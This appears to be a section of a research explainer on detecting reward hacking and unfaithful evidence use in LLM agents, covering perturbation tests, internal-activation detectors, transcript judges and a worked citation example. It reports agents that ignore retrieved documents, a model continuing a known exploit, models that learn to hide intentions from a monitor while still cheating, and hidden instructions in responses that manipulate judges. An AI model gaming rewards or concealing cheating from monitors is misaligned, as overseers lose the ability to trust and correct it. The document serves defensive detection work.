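Developers can test whether an agent uses what it finds by changing the retrieved material and checking whether the agent's next step or answer changes. Call counts and accuracy don't show this. When Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced DeepResearcher's search results with the word "content", the agent carried on as if it had found something. The image agent DeepEyes had the same problem, as its accuracy stayed the same when random image crops replaced the original ones.

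The computation this test requires depends on what the developer measures. Proof-of-Use includes a version of the test in its training reward, and checks only whether the agent's verdict on the documents changes. Each check takes little computation because the software can reuse its stored calculations for the text before the altered passage. Checking whether the final answer changes takes more, because the agent has to complete the rest of the attempt again.

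The alteration also has to be plausible. An agent may notice an obviously broken page, such as one containing only the word "content", and still ignore ordinary pages. Step limits can also distort the result, as they did for the image agents that kept requesting new crops until they ran out of steps.

If a faithfulness test is part of the training reward, as in Proof-of-Use, an agent may learn to pass it without becoming more faithful. Passing a test that was not part of the reward is stronger evidence of faithfulness.

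### Detectors that read model internals

Some hacks leave the text of a response looking normal, so researchers also look for signs of them in a model's internal activations. A table in Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey of reward hacking compares detectors, including some that use only outputs, by the access and computation they need.

| Detector | What it examines | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
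| KL tracking | Total drift from a reference model | Output probabilities | Low |
| Comparison of actions | Differences between the agent's actions and a baseline's | Outputs | Low |
| Evaluator stress test | How a reward model's score responds to changes in format and content | Outputs or probabilities | Medium |
| Adversarial reward auditing | The reward model's activations | Internals | Medium |
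| Energy loss | The size of the trained model's final-layer activations | Internals | Low |
| Internal monitoring of reasoning | The trained model's activations as it reasons | Internals | High |

The survey's comparison shows which detectors a developer could run, but it does not give detection or false-alarm rates, so it does not show which ones work best.

Beigi and colleagues proposed adversarial reward auditing in 2026, which trains a second network, the auditor, on activations from the reward model's next-to-last layer. The auditor learns to separate responses that people would prefer from those that exploit the reward model, even when both get normal-looking scores. It could miss an exploit that produces activations unlike those it was trained on.

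An evaluator stress test changes a response's formatting and, separately, its meaning. If the reward model's score depends mostly on formatting, rising scores during training may reflect better layout rather than better answers. The test examines a learned reward model, so it can't test an answer key. It could be useful for a model that scores faithfulness, though that model's flaws may differ from those of a model that predicts human preferences.

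The energy-loss detector examines the activations in a model's last layer. Miao and colleagues found that the total size of these activations falls sharply during reward hacking, which they interpret as the model relying less on the user's prompt. This could in principle help to detect a search agent that ignores its documents, but that is a different failure from ignoring the prompt.

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to examine what a model has learned. It splits the model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* applied one to models trained on easy, medium and hard problems. Training on hard problems suppressed the largest number of features associated with reasoning. Among runs trained on a single problem, those that did harm tended to suppress such features, while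 those that helped tended to strengthen them. The researchers already knew the results of these runs, which made the comparison easier than predicting harm in a new run.

### Judges that read transcripts

A judge model can read the agent's reasoning and actions and look for signs of cheating. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, but it continued anyway. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who found that monitors caught more reward hacking in coding tasks when they read the reasoning as well as the actions, and that weaker models could sometimes monitor stronger ones.

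This method depends on the reasoning being informative. Other work in the survey found that reasoning models often don't mention the hints they use, and that reinforcement learning can make them use more hints without mentioning them proportionately more often. When Baker and colleagues added the monitor to the training reward, models learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. A judge is therefore more reliable if its verdicts don't affect the reward. Researchers have also shown that hidden instructions inside a response can manipulate the judge.

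Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms if hacking is rare. Xu, Wu and colleagues' small judge agreed with a human 91 per cent of the time. Suppose a judge were right that often on both honest and hacked transcripts, and 20 out of 1,000 transcripts contained a hack. It would flag about 18 of the hacks and 88 honest transcripts, so roughly five in six of its warnings would be wrong. Such a judge could narrow down which transcripts people should read, but a warning alone would not prove a hack.

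### An agent that searches, cites and ignores what it found

Suppose an agent is asked who designed the Sydney Opera House and already knows that it was Jørn Utzon. It runs a web search, finds a page that names Utzon, declares the page helpful, cites it and gives the right answer, but it would have given the same answer whatever the page said.

Most of the tests would miss this. The answer is correct, the citation is valid and the page supports the claim, so every reward term looks normal. The length is also normal, and the agent's choice of tools may be too. The isolated-drift probe doesn't apply because it tests reward terms, not finished agents. A judge would find reasoning that agrees with the page, unless the agent wrote that it already knew the answer.

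A developer could detect the problem by replacing "Jørn Utzon" with "Arne Jacobsen", another Danish architect, in every passage the search returns, then letting the agent continue. All the passages have to change, because otherwise the agent could reasonably rely on one that still names Utzon. The agent's response then shows how it used the passages.

| Answer | Citation | Most likely explanation |
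|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen | Altered page | The agent relied on the page |
| Utzon | Altered page | The agent cited the page but ignored what it said |
| Utzon | None, and the agent points out the conflict | The agent read the page and did not believe it |

As the last row shows, the test should not simply count unchanged answers. Doing so would penalise agents that correctly reject a false page and favour agents that believe anything they read.

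A developer would need to run the test on a few hundred questions, because an agent may ignore a page about a famous building and read carefully about an obscure one. They would then compare the result with that of the model before training. An easier check is to ask about events after the model's training data ends, which the agent can't answer from memory. If its accuracy on those questions is poor even when the search returns the right page, it is probably ignoring what it finds.
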